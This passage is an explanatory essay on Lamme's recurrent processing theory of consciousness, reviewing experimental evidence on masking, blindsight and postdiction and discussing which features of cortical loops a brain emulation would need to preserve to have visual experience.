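# Recurrent processing theory and what a cortical brain emulation would have to preserve

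## What does recurrent processing theory say, and what would it mean to apply it to a brain emulation?

Recurrent processing theory is a theory of consciousness developed mainly by Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam. It holds that a visual experience arises when higher and lower areas of the visual cortex exchange signals in loops, and that this exchange is enough for the experience even when the person cannot report it. Nearly all the research on the theory concerns vision. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces how a particular nervous system, or part of one, works at a chosen level of detail. An emulation of the visual cortex could contain loops much like the biological ones, so we can use the theory to ask whether the emulation would have experiences. It is hard to say, however, which properties of the biological loops matter. Lamme developed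 the theory for living brains, and he has described recurrent processing in terms ranging from the behaviour of particular receptor molecules to the abstract task of grouping the parts of a scene into objects.

### Looking at a crowded picture

Suppose someone turns a page and sees a painting of a village fair, full of people, animals and stalls. The eyes send signals through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. The cortex is a folded sheet of nerve cells a few millimetres thick. Anatomists divide its surface into areas, which differ in their connections and in what their neurons respond to. They divide its thickness into six layers, which differ in their cell types and in where their signals come from and go. Lamme counts some 30 to 40 visual areas in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues,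 2025), a joint paper by advocates of five competing theories. A neuron in V1 fires spikes (brief electrical pulses) when a suitable feature, such as an edge at a particular slant, falls within one small patch of the visual field. One route from V1 leads through area V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, where some neurons respond to whole objects or to faces. Another leads to area MT, where neurons respond to motion.

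In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), Lamme estimated that signals take only about 10 milliseconds to pass each level of this hierarchy, so the new image affects the whole brain, including the areas that prepare movements, within 100 to 150 milliseconds. In a 2010 account, he put the total at about 100 to 120 milliseconds in monkeys and probably about 200 in humans. He calls this first passage of activity from lower to higher areas the feedforward sweep. Neurons respond selectively to colour, depth, motion or shape, and some to faces, from their first spikes, but according to the theory the person with the book has not yet seen anything.

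While the sweep is still reaching the frontal areas, neurons in the visual cortex begin to exchange signals. Feedback connections run from higher areas to lower ones, and horizontal connections link distant neurons within a single area. Recurrent processing is the exchange of signals through these two kinds of connection. A V1 neuron whose patch covers a few brushstrokes of the painting first responds the same way whether the strokes belong to a juggler's coat or to the wall behind him. A little later it fires more strongly if they belong to the coat. Neuroscientists call this difference figure-ground modulation. The strokes inside the patch are identical in the two cases, so the extra activity has to come from neurons that respond to other parts of the picture. Lamme attributes it to recurrent signals.

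The theory also involves the molecules at synapses, the junctions between neurons. When a spike reaches a synapse, an excitatory cell releases the chemical glutamate, which acts on receptors in the receiving cell. AMPA receptors open at once and pass a brief current. NMDA receptors open properly only if the receiving cell is already active. They stay open longer and let in calcium, which can start a lasting change in the strength of the synapse. Lamme pointed out that recurrent processing keeps the sending and receiving neurons active together, the classic condition for such a change, while a single feedforward sweep leaves no lasting trace. He suggested that a link between experience and learning at this molecular level might one day help explain why recurrence produces experience. Mudrik and colleagues still include the involvement of NMDA receptors among the theory's key neural features,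 but qualify it with "possibly".

### The four stages

Lamme divides visual processing into four stages by combining two dimensions. The first is depth, which is how far activity travels from the visual areas towards the frontal regions that serve thought, report and action. Attention largely determines this depth. The second is whether the activity runs only forward or also in loops.

Stage 1 is shallow, feedforward processing. If an experimenter flashes a face and follows it almost at once with a second pattern, called a mask, the subject doesn't see the face. Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues found that a face-specialised area in the temporal lobe still responds to it, so the brain detects a face that the subject doesn't experience.

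Stage 2 is deep feedforward processing. Simon van Gaal and colleagues masked a signal that instructed people to hold back a response. They did not see the signal, but it still reached frontal regions and triggered some of the control processes that a visible signal would have. Lamme often cites this result because it means activity can reach the most "cognitive" parts of the brain and still be unconscious.

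Lamme's main illustration of stage 3, shallow and recurrent processing, is an experiment by Steven Scholte and colleagues, which he described in modified form. Subjects watched a stream of black and white letters at the centre of a screen and reported the white vowels. Occasionally a square, distinguishable only by its texture, appeared around the letters. Afterwards half of the subjects said they had not seen any squares, but recordings of their brain activity showed recurrent interactions between several visual areas in response to the squares. In the painting, the equivalent might be a dog in the corner while the viewer concentrates on the juggler. The visual cortex has separated the dog from the grass, but the viewer has not attended to it and may deny a moment later that there was a dog.

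Stage 4 is deep and recurrent. The loops now include frontal and parietal regions, and the viewer can think about the juggler, remember him and say "there's a juggler". The stages don't happen strictly in numbered order. In Lamme's 2025 description, the deep sweep of stage 2 and the local loops of stage 3 begin at around the same moment, roughly a fifth of a second or less after the picture appears.

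Lamme places experience at stage 3. He relies on the philosopher Ned Block's 1995 distinction between phenomenal experience and access, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) sets out. Phenomenal experience is what it is like to be in a state, such as seeing red. Access is the availability of a content for reasoning, report and the control of action. In everyday life the two go together, and access supplies most of the evidence for experience, since researchers find out what people experience mainly by asking them. Lamme's view is that they occur at different stages in the brain, with seeing at stage 3 and knowing that one sees at stage 4.

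One of Lamme's reasons is that an explanation of vision ought to explain why the viewer sees a single scene, in which colours, outlines and movements belong to particular objects, although different areas process them. Local loops produce such a scene by, for example, grouping strokes into a coat and separating the coat from the wall. Lamme sees nothing in the frontal areas that would explain this unity. His *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (2020) sorts visual functions by whether they continue when a stimulus becomes invisible. Extracting features and assigning them to categories both continue, while he ties the organisation of features into a scene to conscious seeing.

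His other reason is the apparent richness of vision. People shown two versions of a crowded display, one after the other, often miss a change in one item. But if a cue points to the item's location after the first display disappears and before the second appears, they can usually identify what was there. Lamme infers that they saw the whole first display in detail and that they miss the change because the second display overwrote their memory of the first. But the brain may have stored the information unconsciously, with the cue making it conscious only afterward.

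Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of global neuronal workspace theory, would say something close to that. His theory identifies consciousness with the broadcasting of information through a network that includes prefrontal and parietal cortex. He and his colleagues call the states that Lamme puts at stage 3 "preconscious". He also rejects the demand that a theory of consciousness explain perceptual organisation, and thinks it has to explain only why some of it is conscious. Lamme concedes in Mudrik et al. that the dispute comes close to a matter of taste, since each side applies its own criterion of consciousness to the same data. This matters a great deal for emulations, because an emulation of the visual cortex with no frontal lobe might reach stage 3 but could never reach stage 4. Lamme and Dehaene would disagree about whether it was conscious even if they agreed on every fact about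 its activity.

### Necessary, sufficient, or true by definition

Lamme claims that recurrent processing is both necessary and sufficient for visual experience. If he is right, a system without recurrent loops has no visual experience, and one with the right loops in its visual areas has it even without attention, memory or speech. A 2008 review, *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*, found strong evidence that recurrence may be necessary but considered the case for its sufficiency unclear. In *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), Tsuchiya and van Boxtel doubted both claims. They questioned necessity because a person might consciously take in the gist of a scene from the feedforward sweep alone, and sufficiency because recordings show recurrent processing in response to objects that the subject does not see.

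Lamme's argument that recurrence is sufficient for experience starts from an undisputed case, in which loops span both visual and frontal areas and the person reports an experience. Either the recurrence or the frontal involvement could be what makes this state conscious. Masked stimuli activate frontal neurons without producing any experience, so Lamme ruled out frontal activity by itself and concluded that recurrence makes the state conscious. But the masking results show only that frontal activity without loops is not enough. Experience could still require both loops and frontal involvement, which is roughly what Dehaene believes. Lamme therefore needs further support, and he cites the link between recurrence and learning, the unity of the visual scene, and agreement with Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which also makes interaction among the parts of a system central to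 consciousness.

He knew that no report could settle the question, because if a subject fails to report a square, one can always say that the subject saw it and forgot. He therefore proposed giving neural evidence the same standing as behaviour, and suggested that scientists could even "define consciousness as recurrent processing". He noted that zoologists class dolphins as mammals, with good reason, despite appearances. Neuroscientists might likewise class an unreported state as conscious if it shares the key neural features of reported ones. Readers often overlook that he did not claim this definition was ultimately correct, only that the approach was the right one, and that he invited rival neural definitions.

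The 2008 review objected that only the recurrent processing itself would then show that an unreported experience had occurred, so it is hard to see how to test the claim. This is a serious problem for applying the theory outside the brain. Experiments on people can support the definition where report and recurrence coincide, but they cannot show how far it extends beyond similar cases, and an emulation differs from all of those.

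If recurrent processing is necessary for experience, an emulation without feedback has no experiences, but one with feedback may or may not have them. Concluding that an emulation does have experiences requires the more contested claim that recurrent processing is sufficient. That claim could attribute experience too widely, because recurrent circuits occur throughout the brain, including parts that have no apparent connection with experience, and simple electronic devices contain feedback too. Lamme's *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018) discusses this problem and whether theories such as his need a "missing ingredient" that would set a lower limit on which beings or devices are conscious. The 2006 paper had already referred to recurrent interactions "of sufficient strength", without giving a measure of strength. The most natural candidate for the missing ingredient in his later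 work is perceptual organisation, which would mean that a loop counts only if it helps group features into objects. This requirement would exclude a thermostat but probably not a good emulation of the visual cortex.

### What an emulation is, and how much detail it has

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished simulating a brain from emulating it in a 2008 roadmap, and *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts their terms. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever internal means. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to a level of detail that its builders choose. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent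 one, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

Two systems can describe the painting in the same words even if only one of them has recurrent loops. According to recurrent processing theory, only that one could have consciously seen it. Good behaviour is therefore evidence of experience only if we also know something about the processes behind it. An emulation is a better candidate for experience than a simulation because its builders set out to reproduce those processes.

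They still have to decide where to stop. Modellers commonly work at one of four levels.

| Level | What the program computes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed neurons | Voltages in many parts of each cell, the opening and closing of ion channels, often separate AMPA and NMDA currents | Most of the chemistry inside the cell |
| Simple spiking neurons | One voltage for each cell and the time of every spike | The cell's shape and most of its channels |
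| Firing rates | The average pulse rate of each neuron or small population | The times of individual spikes |
| Whole-area averages | One or a few numbers for the activity of an entire area | Differences between the neurons of that area |

The most detailed models use equations like those Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, which calculate the current through each type of ion channel from moment to moment. The simplest spiking models, called integrate-and-fire models, track a single running total instead. Incoming signals push the total up, and it leaks away with time. When it crosses a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the total. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) argued for developing a set of simulators, rather than just one, at different levels of biological detail to connect what neurons do with what whole brain systems do.

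Loops survive even in very coarse models. Let r₁ stand for the average activity of V1 and r₄ for that of V4. A minimal model of the two areas is:

τ dr₁/dt = −r₁ + F(I + w₁₄ r₄)

τ dr₄/dt = −r₄ + F(w₄₁ r₁)

Here I is the input from the eyes, τ sets how quickly activity changes, and F converts the total input to an area into a level of activity. The strength of the feedforward connection from V1 to V4 is w₄₁, and the strength of the feedback connection is w₁₄. If w₁₄ is zero, the model has only a feedforward sweep; otherwise the two areas affect each other in a loop. Two equations are therefore enough for a minimal form of recurrence. Representing figure-ground modulation takes more than a single number for all of V1, such as a separate rate for each small group of neurons, because the modulation is a difference in activity between V1 neurons responding to the juggler's coat and those responding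 to the wall.

Nobody knows which details a faithful emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question, and the details they list as possibly important include glial cells, hormones and the diffusion of signalling molecules. Teams have used large clusters of processors to run simulations that approach the scale of the human brain, but with much simplified neurons. No one has yet recorded every spike from most of the neurons of any animal, and builders would want that sort of data to check an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues judge an emulation by how well it predicts biological activity, and they deliberately leave consciousness aside. An emulation might pass every test of that kind and still lack whatever produces experience, or it might fail some of them for reasons unrelated to experience.

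The question bears on moral status because an emulation that has experiences might suffer. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that operators could copy such systems and run them at high speed, which could multiply the suffering enormously. Protecting systems that feel nothing would also do harm, because it would take resources from people and animals that do feel.

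### Three readings of the theory

"Recurrent processing" refers to something that happens in the cortex. Applying the term to a computer requires deciding what kind of thing it refers to there, and there are three possible answers.

On the neural reading, the theory is a claim about loops in biological cortex. Much of the 2006 paper plainly reads this way, since it defines consciousness in neural terms and discusses receptors and synaptic change. A computer emulation contains no cortex, so on this reading it lacks experience if cortical loops are necessary for all experience, and falls outside the theory if they are only how animals like us come to have it.

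On the causal-structure reading, the theory applies to any physical system whose parts act on one another in loops. The system doesn't have to be living tissue, but its physical arrangement matters. A chip that gives each neuron its own circuit and connects the circuits in both directions clearly has such loops. An ordinary computer stores the neurons as numbers in memory, which a processor fetches and updates in turn, so it is much less clear that one neuron acts on another in the required sense.

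The algorithmic reading is the most permissive. It applies the theory to any computation in which later results feed back into earlier stages, whatever hardware runs it. The two equations above fit that description when a computer solves them step by step, although a defender of this reading may still require the feedback to contribute to perception.

Lamme's published statements do not settle which reading he intends. Mudrik and colleagues include a table in which advocates of each theory list its commitments, and two of the entries for recurrent processing theory are less strictly biological than the 2006 position. The first gives the theory's commitment as functionalism "with structural implementation" and adds that the relevant functions "happen to be mediated" by recurrent interactions in most brains. Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on what a system's states do, not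 on what they are made of. The phrase "happen to" suggests that something other than recurrent loops could in principle do the same job. The second entry allows that insects might share the basic mechanisms of experience. Insects have no cerebral cortex, so this is hard to reconcile with the neural reading unless one widens it from cortex to nervous tissue in general.

Chandaria and colleagues class the theory as computational functionalism, which would favour the algorithmic reading. But in the same passage they count the "causal topology" of the processing among the functions that matter, and elsewhere they treat a system's causal structure as a separate, deeper level than its computations. Their classification is therefore also compatible with the causal-structure reading. The choice between the two readings is decisive for an emulation that someone has rewritten as a program without loops.

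Suppose a laboratory builds a spiking model of V1 and V4, runs it on an ordinary computing cluster, shows it the painting of the fair, and finds strong figure-ground modulation at the right moment and in the right neurons. On the algorithmic reading, the model sees the juggler if recurrence is sufficient. On the causal-structure reading, we would have to examine the cluster and how its processors exchange data before deciding whether it does. On the neural reading, the recordings would show only that the laboratory understands the visual cortex well. The readings also differ over the model's finer details. An NMDA receptor could matter in itself on the neural reading, but on the algorithmic reading it matters only if leaving it out would change what the loops compute.

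## How good is the evidence that recurrent processing produces experience?

The evidence that recurrent processing is necessary for visual experience is better than the evidence that it is sufficient, although most of the experiments on necessity allow some other explanation. To show necessity, an experimenter has to block recurrent processing, leave the feedforward sweep intact, and find that the experience disappears. Several laboratories have come fairly close to doing this. Sufficiency is much harder to show because the decisive cases are those in which the subject reports nothing, and researchers disagree about what could count as evidence of experience in such cases.

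### Masking

Johannes Fahrenfort, Steven Scholte and Lamme ran roughly the right experiment in 2007. Volunteers tried to detect a square that differed from its background only in texture, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. When a mask followed the square, they detected it no better than chance. The square still set off a feedforward sweep, seen in the early response of visual areas beyond V1, but the later signals that the researchers associate with recurrent feedback were missing.

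The timing of masks fits this account. A mask typically follows its target by 50 to 100 milliseconds, according to *A new low*, the philosopher Benjamin Kozuch's defence and revision of the theory. By then the target's sweep has passed through much of the visual cortex, so the mask would arrive just as the target's loops are forming and replace them with its own. Kozuch also describes an experiment by Tony Ro and colleagues (2003), who disrupted early visual areas with a magnetic pulse 100 to 140 milliseconds after the mask. The target became visible again, presumably because the pulse interrupted the mask's loops and spared the target's.

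Some researchers explain masking without feedback from higher areas. They propose that neurons responding to the mask inhibit neighbours responding to the target, and that the target's signal is too weak to recover. This inhibition runs through horizontal connections within an area, which Lamme includes in his broad sense of recurrence. The explanation therefore competes more with his emphasis on feedback than with recurrence in that broad sense.

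Lamme himself raised the possibility that experience may depend on prolonged firing in high-level neurons, and that recurrent loops matter only because they normally sustain it. Recurrent processing always comes with longer activity in these neurons, and how long face-selective cells keep firing correlates strongly with how visible a masked face is. He proposed disrupting the feedback to V1 while recording from face-selective cells, to see whether an experience could continue with only their activity. The answer would matter for an emulation, since a programmer could easily keep the units of a higher area active for a few hundred milliseconds without any feedback.

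In *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?*, Tsuchiya and van Boxtel doubted that recurrence is necessary because the sweep alone might convey a conscious gist of a scene. People can tell very quickly whether a picture shows a beach or a street. But Lamme grants that the sweep assigns things to categories, so a fast and correct answer doesn't show that the experience came equally fast. If the picture isn't masked, loops also have time to form before the person describes it. Supporting the objection would require a case in which people report experiencing the gist while their visual cortex shows a sweep and no recurrence, which is difficult to establish with present recordings.

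### Stimulating V1 and the motion area

Masking interferes with the brain through the eyes, so the mask and the target both travel through V1. Transcranial magnetic stimulation acts on the cortex more directly. A coil held against the scalp produces a brief magnetic pulse, which can excite the tissue below it or disrupt its activity. A pulse over the motion area MT (also called V5) often makes people see a phosphene, a small streak of moving light that isn't there.

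In what Kozuch calls the flagship study for the theory, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh (2001) produced phosphenes with a magnetic pulse to MT, then suppressed V1 with a second pulse. When the second pulse came about 25 milliseconds after the first, the subjects saw no phosphene. The activity had started in MT, so V1 was not needed to carry a signal from the eyes. V1 must have contributed something after MT became active, and the obvious candidate is its part in a loop with MT.

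This is probably the best single piece of evidence that recurrent processing is necessary for experience, but it does not quite demonstrate a loop. It shows that V1 has to be working shortly after MT becomes active. A one-way signal from MT back to V1 would explain that, if the experience depended on what then happened in V1. Full recurrent processing also requires V1 to send a signal back to MT.

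Other experiments use real stimuli. Vahe Amassian and colleagues (1989) found that a pulse over the back of the head 80 to 100 milliseconds after a stimulus appeared prevented people from seeing it. That is probably too late to block the sweep through V1. Juha Silvanto and colleagues (2005) compared the effects of pulses over V1 and MT. If V1 only passed signals forward, pulses over V1 should do the most damage at an earlier time than pulses over MT. Lamme emphasises the opposite pattern, in which disrupting V1 at around 100 milliseconds abolishes awareness, while pulses over higher areas do their damage earlier. He concludes that the late pulses to V1 mainly disrupt feedback.

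Evan Center and colleagues (2019) argued that pulses in such experiments may come early enough to interfere with the feedforward signal, in which case the experiments don't separate the effects of feedforward and recurrent processing. Kozuch mentions this criticism but doesn't resolve it. He also lists a study by Hurme and colleagues (2019) as supporting evidence, although its title states that V1 activity in the feedforward and early feedback periods is necessary "for both conscious and unconscious motion perception". If unconscious perception also needs late V1 activity, then suppressing that activity may only deprive the brain of information about the stimulus. The results would then show that V1 feedback is important for vision, but not that it has any special connection with experience.

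### Blindsight

People who lose V1 on one side of the brain become blind in the opposite half of the visual field. Some of them can still point to a light there, or say which way something moved, if an experimenter persuades them to guess. They do much better than chance while insisting that they see nothing, a condition called blindsight. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric et al., 2022) examines how well different theories of consciousness explain it.

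Recurrent processing theory offers an explanation of blindsight. Some fibres from the eyes reach MT and other visual areas through the thalamus or the midbrain without passing through V1. In macaques, between 20 and 30 per cent of the cells in visual areas beyond V1 still respond after surgeons remove V1. These cells could extract simple features such as motion in a feedforward sweep and so guide a patient's guesses. According to Lamme, the brain can't form the loops that would turn these features into an experience without V1. The explanation also fits a study of 17 patients with V1 damage, in which everyone with blindsight had intact connections to MT from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the visual part of the thalamus.

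The theory depends on the patients being right when they deny seeing anything. Sceptics argue that they have dim, degraded experiences and have become very reluctant to call them seeing. Some patients perform better when experimenters ask whether they were "aware" of something than when they ask whether they "saw" it. Against the sceptics, patients discriminate between two stimuli better than they detect whether there was a stimulus, even after a mathematical correction for the difference between the tasks. Derrien and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a well-known patient, GY, had to give the opposite of the correct answer, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left. He could follow the arrows in an ordinary task without awareness, but he fell to chance when he had to reverse them. He seems to have been unable to use the information as a person uses something he sees.

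GY's case is complicated, however, because he sometimes reports being aware of a fast-moving stimulus without seeing it, which researchers call type II blindsight. Garric and colleagues describe another condition, blindsense, in which patients reliably feel that something is there but can't discriminate between stimuli even when forced to guess. They found it in half of the patients they tested, but its status is still disputed. Derrien and colleagues think recurrent processing theory explains ordinary blindsight well but doesn't explain these residual experiences. They considered whether V2, the area next to V1, might support the experiences through surviving loops, but found no evidence that such loops exist. They suggest instead that some signals still reach the frontal and attentional systems, which register that something has happened without supplying a visual picture of it.

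Kozuch accepts that some people have visual experiences without a working V1, and he identifies three kinds of case. Some half-blind patients who are shown a simple figure across the middle of the visual field get an afterimage of the whole figure, including the half that fell in the blind field. The patient GY saw a moving phosphene in his blind field when experimenters stimulated MT on both sides of his brain, but not when they stimulated only the damaged side. And people with Riddoch syndrome, who are otherwise blind from V1 damage, sometimes see fast motion, which they describe as movement with no shape or colour.

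Kozuch's explanation is that usually only V1 can start the loops, but other routes can sometimes replace it. MT has dense connections with its counterpart in the opposite hemisphere and with the thalamus, and injury may strengthen them. GY's phosphene also appeared only if the damaged side received its pulse before the intact side, which suggests a specific exchange of signals rather than a general increase in activity. Kozuch therefore predicts that repeating Pascual-Leone and Walsh's experiment with an additional pulse to MT on the other side of the head might bring the phosphene back, because that area could replace the suppressed V1.

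That is a good prediction, but the substitute loops are still only inferred from anatomy and timing. Kozuch points out that imaging found more activity in V2 when GY was aware of a moving stimulus. But the same study also found more activity in his prefrontal cortex, which Dehaene's theory would predict. If Kozuch is right, an emulation would not need a faithful copy of V1, only something that makes loops form as reliably as V1 does in a healthy brain.

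### Loops without a report

Supporters and critics agree that recurrent activity sometimes occurs when a subject reports nothing. The clearest example comes from a study of monkeys. *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (Hans Supèr, Henk Spekreijse and Lamme, 2001) reports recordings from V1 while monkeys looked for figures that differed from the background in texture. When a monkey missed a figure, the part of the V1 response later than about 100 milliseconds was selectively suppressed. Evidence suggests that this late part depends on feedback from higher areas, so the result seems to support Lamme, with feedback present when the monkey sees the figure and absent when it doesn't.

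The experimenters then increased the number of catch trials, which contained no figure. This made the monkeys more cautious about reporting one. The late signals now also appeared on trials where the monkeys failed to report the figure. Taken at face value, that refutes the claim that recurrence is sufficient for experience.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of decisions about faint stimuli, shows why Lamme doesn't take it at face value. The theory assumes that each trial produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies because the nervous system is noisy. The observer says "yes" if the evidence exceeds a criterion. Let the evidence have a standard deviation of 1, with an average of 0 when there is no figure and an average of d′ when there is one. For a criterion k, the proportions of hits (figures correctly reported) and false alarms are:

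hits = Φ(d′ − k)

false alarms = Φ(−k)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the proportion of a bell curve lying below a given value. Suppose d′ is 2. With k at 1, the observer reports 84 per cent of the figures and gives false alarms on 16 per cent of the empty trials. If k rises to 2, false alarms fall to about 2 per cent, but the observer reports only half of the figures, even though they produce the same evidence as before. More catch trials plausibly raise k without changing d′, so a monkey may have seen a figure as well as it used to and decided not to risk a response.

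This is a reasonable defence in the monkey's case, because the experimenters knew they had changed the animal's willingness to respond. But the formula does not establish that the evidence is the experience. Someone who thinks experience arises at the decision stage can accept every number in the example and still say that the monkey saw fewer figures when its criterion went up.

The human counterpart is the inattention experiment by Scholte and colleagues, in which half of the subjects denied having seen the squares. The unreported squares still evoked recurrent activity, but it stayed within visual areas. When people reported the squares, the signals showed wider interactions, possibly involving frontal and parietal cortex. Lamme argues that the difference lies in memory. The experimenters asked about the squares afterwards, so the subjects may have seen them and immediately forgotten them.

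He supports this with research on very brief visual memory, often called iconic memory. In George Sperling's experiments, people saw a grid of letters for a fraction of a second. They said they had seen all the letters but could name only about four. Yet they could name most of the letters in any row that a tone indicated just after the grid vanished. Information about nearly the whole grid had therefore outlasted the display, and people lost most of it while reporting the rest. The cued change-detection experiments described earlier extend this method to pictures of objects. Lamme takes both to show a detailed but brief representation that the next scene or eye movement erases.

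Sperling's subjects said that they saw all the letters, which agrees with Lamme's claim that they experienced more than they could name. The subjects who missed the squares, however, said that they hadn't seen them. Iconic memory makes it believable that experiences can vanish before anyone reports them, but it can't show that people who deny having had an experience had one.

### Can anyone test for an unreported experience?

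Lamme divides the conditions in which people fail to report a stimulus into those that remove experience, such as blindsight and deep masking, and those that may remove only the report, such as inattention and the split brain, in which surgeons have cut the connections between the hemispheres. He believes blindsight patients who say they see nothing because stimuli in the blind field never prompt them to act spontaneously, even after long training, and because no manipulation restores normal vision there. By contrast, an important unattended stimulus, such as one's own name, can capture attention at any time, so the information is available even when the person isn't using it.

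This gives him a principled way to sort the cases, but it relies on access. He concludes that blindsight patients lack experience partly because they cannot access the information, while his theory says that experience doesn't depend on access. He could reply that permanent inaccessibility is only a symptom of missing recurrent loops. His conclusion would then rest on the loops alone, and *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* objects that nothing except recurrent processing indicates the unreported experience. Dehaene and colleagues, who classify such states as preconscious, likewise doubted that science could determine whether these states involve any experience.

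Lamme predicts that if unreported recurrent processing involves experience, what people learn from unreported stimuli should follow how the stimuli look and not their physical properties. In a related test, Bruno Breitmeyer, Tony Ro and Neel Singhal used blue or green rings to mask blue, green and white discs, so that people couldn't tell the discs apart. A masked white disc helped people name a green ring faster than a blue one. But when people tried to name the white disc itself, they tended to call it blue. The white in the experiment was physically closer to green, so the masked disc affected people according to its wavelengths and not its apparent colour. The theory predicts this if masking removes the recurrent loops.

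The more informative experiment would use stimuli that people miss through inattention, because the recurrent loops still operate in those cases. Lamme would then predict that the effect follows apparent colour. If it clearly did, the result would show that local loops compute apparent colour, but Dehaene could still say that they do so unconsciously. Experiments can therefore strengthen or weaken the claim that recurrence is sufficient for experience, but only for people who already accept that some feature other than report is a sign of experience.

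### Loops without experience?

Critics have also looked for cases in which recurrence occurs but experience seems truly absent. Tsuchiya and van Boxtel doubted that recurrence is sufficient for experience because of recordings from studies of perceptual suppression, in which a stimulus stays in front of the eyes but the viewer stops seeing it. The best-known form is binocular rivalry. If one eye is shown horizontal stripes and the other vertical ones, people see mostly one set at a time, and the two alternate every few seconds. Tsuchiya and van Boxtel agreed with Lamme that attention and consciousness are independent processes, so their objection doesn't depend on equating experience with attention.

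Kozuch answers several imaging studies by looking at how strongly the visual cortex responded. In an early study by Dehaene and colleagues, hidden words produced 5 per cent of the frontal and parietal activation that visible words did. Critics took this as support for the workspace theory, but activation had also fallen to 19 per cent in visual areas beyond V1 and to 9 per cent in the fusiform cortex, a higher visual region. In a rivalry experiment, the suppressed stripes produced about 10 per cent of the activation that the visible ones did. Kozuch infers that loops probably never formed in these cases, so the studies don't show recurrence without experience.

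Kozuch is right that these results fail to refute the theory, but weak activation is poor evidence that loops are missing. Brain imaging measures changes in blood oxygen, and we can't tell a faint loop from a faint sweep by those changes alone. Kozuch also has to treat one group of results differently. In motion-induced blindness, a moving background makes a stationary spot disappear from view, and activity rises in the part of the visual cortex that represents the spot. He suggests that the extra activity comes from inhibition of the spot or from the brain filling in the background. He may well be right, but if low activity means that there are no loops and high activity can mean suppression, the amount of activity isn't good evidence for or against the theory.

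Bram van Vugt and colleagues (2018) took more direct measurements, recording from visual and frontal cortex while monkeys reported whether a faint stimulus had appeared. Signals from a stimulus could fade at several points on the way from visual to frontal cortex. Reported stimuli caused strong, sustained activity in frontal cortex, while unreported ones caused weaker activity that soon died away. The researchers explained this with a model in which a stimulus becomes reportable once it triggers a self-amplifying burst of activity in higher areas, much as Dehaene's theory proposes.

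The finding is a problem for anyone who expects recurrence in visual cortex to explain report, which Lamme does not. He would say that the monkey had no experience if the signal faded before visual areas began to exchange it, and that it had an experience it could not report if the signal faded on the way from visual to frontal cortex. The study shows where the signal fades when the monkey fails to report a stimulus, but not in which of those cases the monkey also failed to see it.

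The largest recent test left the same question open. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an experiment with 256 participants that advocates of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory had helped to design. Participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects and letters for different lengths of time while researchers recorded brain activity using three methods. Occipital and lateral temporal cortex, towards the back of the brain, stayed active as long as the stimulus lasted. Frontal cortex carried some information about what people saw but lacked some details, and it generally did not show the burst of activity that the workspace theory had predicted when the stimulus disappeared. The researchers also didn't find the lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain that integrated information theory had predicted.

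Lamme's theory was not one of the two that the experiment tested. The sustained visual activity fits it, since a lasting experience ought to have a lasting basis, and the weak frontal response at the end fits any theory that locates experience in sensory cortex. The missing synchrony fits less well. If continued experience requires areas to keep exchanging signals, one might expect their activity to stay coordinated, although areas can exchange signals without the kind of synchrony that the experiment measured. Participants could see every stimulus, so the experiment had no unseen condition in which to look for recurrent processing without experience.

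### Two lines that merge into one

Matthias Michel and Adrien Doerig (2021) more directly challenged theories that place experience in sensory cortex. They used postdictive effects, in which a later stimulus changes how people perceive an earlier one. For example, when a green disc quickly follows a red disc, people see a single yellow disc. The brain must have held the information about the red disc for a while without producing an experience of red.

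Kozuch discusses the two most important experiments, both of which use verniers. A vernier is a pair of short vertical lines, one above the other, with a slight sideways offset. Frank Scharnowski and colleagues (2009) showed five people two verniers in quick succession, each for 30 milliseconds and with opposite offsets. They saw one nearly straight vernier and could not report the two separately. A magnetic pulse over the back of the head changed which vernier dominated what they saw. Pulses 45 to 95 milliseconds after the first vernier appeared favoured the second, and pulses between 95 and 370 milliseconds favoured the first. Leila Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues (2019) put verniers into a stream of lines that seemed to move outwards across the screen. An offset at the start and an opposite offset up to 450 milliseconds later cancelled out, so people saw straight lines moving. Even people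 who knew about the cancellation could not report the first offset on its own when the second followed 290 milliseconds later.

Recurrent loops take much less than a few hundred milliseconds to form. Michel and Doerig conclude that recurrent processing in the visual cortex maintains a stable representation of the first vernier even though the person doesn't experience it. That would be a counterexample to the claim that recurrent processing is sufficient for experience. Lamme can't easily attribute the lack of experience to poor memory or inattention, since people are looking for the offset and still can't find it.

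Kozuch replies that the representation isn't stable. When two different shapes appear in the same place at almost the same time, the neurons that respond to each may suppress one another until the visual system settles on an interpretation. Scharnowski and colleagues preferred this kind of explanation themselves. On this view, the pulse can still change the outcome at 370 milliseconds because the visual system hasn't settled yet.

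Neither experiment measured recurrent activity, so both sides are inferring it from the elapsed time. The orderly effect of the pulses seems to favour Michel and Doerig on one point. If early pulses help one vernier and late pulses help the other, the brain probably keeps at least partly separate traces of the two rather than a confused mixture. But separate traces could still compete, and Kozuch's reply requires only competition. The experiments do rule out the simplest version of the theory, on which any information that circulates in visual loops for long enough becomes conscious.

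### Kozuch's revised theory

Kozuch therefore limits his version to simple visual contents such as brightness, colour, shape and motion, and divides it into three claims:

- Such a content is conscious if and only if recurrent loops represent it stably, actionably and "in the right way".
- Loops between early visual areas and mid-level ones, such as MT, are sufficient for this kind of experience.
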